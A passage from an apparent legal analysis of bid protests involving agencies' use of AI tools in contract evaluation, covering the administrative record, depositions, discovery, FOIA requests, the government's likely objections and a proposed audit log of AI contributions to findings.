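The case for including AI material in the record is strongest for the tool's output. If an evaluator based a weakness on a tool's summary of the staffing plan, the agency relied on that summary, much as it would on a colleague's notes. The case for prompts is nearly as strong, especially if an evaluator asked the tool about something the solicitation didn't mention. A judge might well treat logs as outside evidence and apply *Axiom*. The company would then have to explain why the judge couldn't review the evaluation without them, perhaps because the output no longer exists and the agency won't say who used the tool.

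An expert's opinion that a weakness reads as if a machine wrote it would face the same test and probably fail, because a judge doesn't need an expert to compare the weakness with the proposal. Such an opinion would also be poor evidence. In Salient's case, the evaluators praised Omni's earlier work for "directly mirroring" what the agency needed, a phrase that either a contracting official or a chatbot could have written.

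A judge can't add AI output to the record if the agency has deleted it, and Special Operations Command's clause about not saving report data creates that danger. Deleting an AI draft is also a risk for the agency, which then needs enough other material in the file to support its finding. Crowell & Moring's *COFC* describes a dispute over a canceled Defense Information Systems Agency procurement, in which the judge noted that a lack of further documents might call the agency's justification into question.

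### Depositions

A company might also ask to question the evaluators under oath. The main precedent is the Federal Circuit's *Impresa Construzioni Geom. Domenico Garufi v. United States* (2001), about a Navy contract for maintenance and other services at a base in Sicily. Without giving reasons, the contracting officer had certified that the winning joint venture had a satisfactory record of integrity. But the officer had papers showing that an Italian court had found that the former head of two of its member companies rigged bids at the same base.

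The appeals court held that a judge can demand an explanation only if evidence in the record suggests that the decision was arbitrary. It called this a heavy burden but decided that the bidder had met it. The court allowed a deposition on whether the officer had enough information about the winner's integrity and on what basis the officer had approved the winner, but it barred questions about the officer's mental process.

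If AI drafted a finding, a lawyer could probably ask the evaluator, "What did you rely on when you wrote that TRAX proposed mirroring?" An honest answer would reveal whether the evaluator used a tool. Asking "Why did you trust the tool?" is closer to the forbidden kind of question.

TRAX had a reasonable argument under *Impresa* because the Army had not explained the mistake it conceded. The government could have answered that the award rested on Southwest Range's strengths, for which the record contained reasons, so the judge did not need to know how a harmless mistake arose. That answer is probably stronger, unless TRAX could show that whatever caused the mistake also affected the evaluation of those strengths.

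Even if TRAX had won that argument, it might not have got a deposition. The Federal Circuit noted in *Impresa* that courts normally send a case back to the agency for an explanation, but it ordered testimony because a single officer was responsible for the decision. An evaluation board reaches its findings by consensus, so a judge might prefer a written explanation from the Army.

Companies have had mixed results when asking for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. In *Orion International Technologies v. United States* (2004), five years before *Axiom*, a Court of Federal Claims judge allowed some discovery over an alleged misrepresentation in proposals. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. USA* (2019), a judge of the same court refused to complete or supplement the record or allow limited discovery. Pillsbury's *Agency Can Take Offeror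 at Its Word* reports another refusal in November 2025, in a case where the protester alleged that the winner had misrepresented who would run the project.

These cases are a reason to doubt that discovery would have revealed as much in the TRAX lawsuit as Ira Rushing hoped. Rushing, the Tully Rinckey lawyer, told Federal News Network that if the case survived a motion to dismiss, discovery would be "where a lot of the news will come from." He pointed out that courts elsewhere were treating information about AI use as discoverable. But a company has to justify discovery in a bid protest, even though it is routine in ordinary lawsuits. TRAX might have got the board's prompts by asking the judge to complete the record, but it could not have counted on a wide search of the Army's systems.

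### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can file a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request without evidence of wrongdoing, which offers a way around the circular problem. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025) lists information from such requests among the evidence that can overcome the presumption that officials acted properly. It also lists officials' public statements that contradict the agency's explanation, and decisions made unusually quickly. In an AI case, a company might find an Army article praising a tool's role in a competition where the Army had denied using one, or records showing that a board evaluated three long proposals in two days.

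A company would do best to request records about the AI tool, such as the contracting office's AI licenses, user instructions and training slides, rather than records about the competition. It could request them even before bidding. These records would not prove that anyone used the tool on a particular proposal, but they might support a suspicion of AI use well enough for the company to raise it in a protest. If the company requested the evaluators' drafts, the agency would probably invoke FOIA's exemptions for privileged internal documents and trade secrets.

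Time is the other limitation. TRAX sued about five months after the award, and an agency can easily take longer than that to release documents.

In *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, David Smalley expects that a successful protest over AI use could prompt a surge of FOIA requests from losing bidders. Smalley works for Seekr, which sells AI to the defense sector.

### The government's likely objections

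The government would probably argue that AI output is only a draft and that the board's final report is what counts. This argument is persuasive if evaluators read the proposal and rewrote the draft, but it fails if they copied the draft into the report word for word. A judge could privately compare the draft with the report before deciding whether the company's lawyers should see the draft.

The government could also claim the deliberative-process privilege, which protects internal advice and drafts so that officials can speak frankly before they decide. An evaluator's prompt, such as "I think this staffing plan is weak, find me support," might qualify because it reveals what the evaluator was thinking. The privilege is harder to apply to the tool's reply, because possible disclosure doesn't change what software writes. But the reply may repeat the evaluator's thinking, and an agency might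 have to black out parts of it. The privilege generally doesn't cover purely factual material, such as which pages the tool retrieved.

Finally, the government would rely on the presumption that officials acted properly. *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (2022) calls this presumption elastic and notes that courts have extended it to presume that an agency's record is complete. Courts rarely explain how they are using it.

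*Oak Grove* shows how much the presumption can help an agency. Two former employees of the winning company had sent emails alleging misconduct by the board's chair. The Army obtained a sworn denial from the chair and interviewed other people, but it did not interview the chair or the two former employees. The Federal Circuit ruled the investigation reasonable. If the Army had answered TRAX with sworn statements from every board member that they had used no AI, a judge would probably have looked no further.

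The presumption that evaluators followed the rules is less useful when the agency hasn't denied using AI. No federal acquisition rule bans evaluators from using it, so they could have followed the rules and still used it. A judge could presume at most that they checked what the tool produced, and the conceded error at White Sands is some evidence that they didn't.

### A record that would settle the question

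An agency could avoid most of this argument by recording how a tool contributed to each finding. The table shows what such a record might contain for the invented night-shift example, in which a tool mistook staffing during range closures for normal staffing.

| Item | Example | What it would help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, version and settings | Whether someone can repeat the test |
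| Prompt | "Assess the plan for night staffing" | Whether the evaluator asked about the announced criteria |
| Source passages | Page 41, but not page 18 | Whether the tool had the relevant text |
| Raw output | "Only two technicians for the night shift" | Whether the error began with the tool |
| Reviewer | Evaluator 3 | Who adopted the finding |
| Changes | None | Whether the evaluator rewrote anything |
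| Time | Draft at 10:02, approved at 10:03 | How long the evaluator had to check the draft |

With a record like this for the mirroring weakness, the Army could have shown within minutes whether a tool wrote the finding and which part of TRAX's proposal the tool had read. Some items would still need interpretation, since an evaluator who approved a draft in one minute may have been careless or may have read the whole proposal the day before. Rerunning the prompt might produce a different answer, so the agency needs to save the original output as well as the means of recreating it.

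Smalley similarly wants agencies to be able to trace every AI output to its evidence, keep a durable record of what the system did, give affected companies a way to challenge the result, and test the system continuously. His test is whether an agency could produce the record of a six-month-old decision without advance notice. Smalley's employer benefits if agencies keep buying AI, and perhaps if they pay for auditing features, but his advice is sensible because agencies already have to document the reasons for their awards.

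Storing the records would cost very little. If a tool drafts 60 findings and the agency saves a full 200,000-token proposal with each one, the competition would produce roughly 60 megabytes of text, or 1 megabyte per finding. If evaluators spend three minutes explaining each decision to keep, change or delete a draft, that adds three hours of work. Securing the logs, which contain bidders' secrets, and having lawyers review them for privileged material during a protest would cost more.

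Agencies may worry more that the logs would encourage protests. A losing bidder might discover that the tool had suggested a strength for its proposal and an evaluator had deleted it, then argue that the proposal deserved that strength. Most such protests should fail, because GAO does not require an agency to explain why a feature received no strength. But the agency would still have to answer them, and a protest at GAO can pause the work.

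On the other hand, an agency with good logs could answer a false accusation quickly, and some companies might drop their protests after seeing them. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. Smalley notes that protests at GAO have declined over the past decade, but the decline began before evaluators had AI tools, so it is little help in predicting how logging would affect protests.

An agency could reduce the risk by keeping complete logs but releasing only the entries for findings that a company specifically challenges, and only to that company's outside lawyers under a protective order. At the debriefing, the agency could give every losing bidder page citations for each weakness. Logs would not capture an evaluator's use of a personal chatbot, so the agency should have everyone on the board sign a statement listing any AI they used. Each statement would take a few minutes, and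 the agency could collect them before announcing the award.
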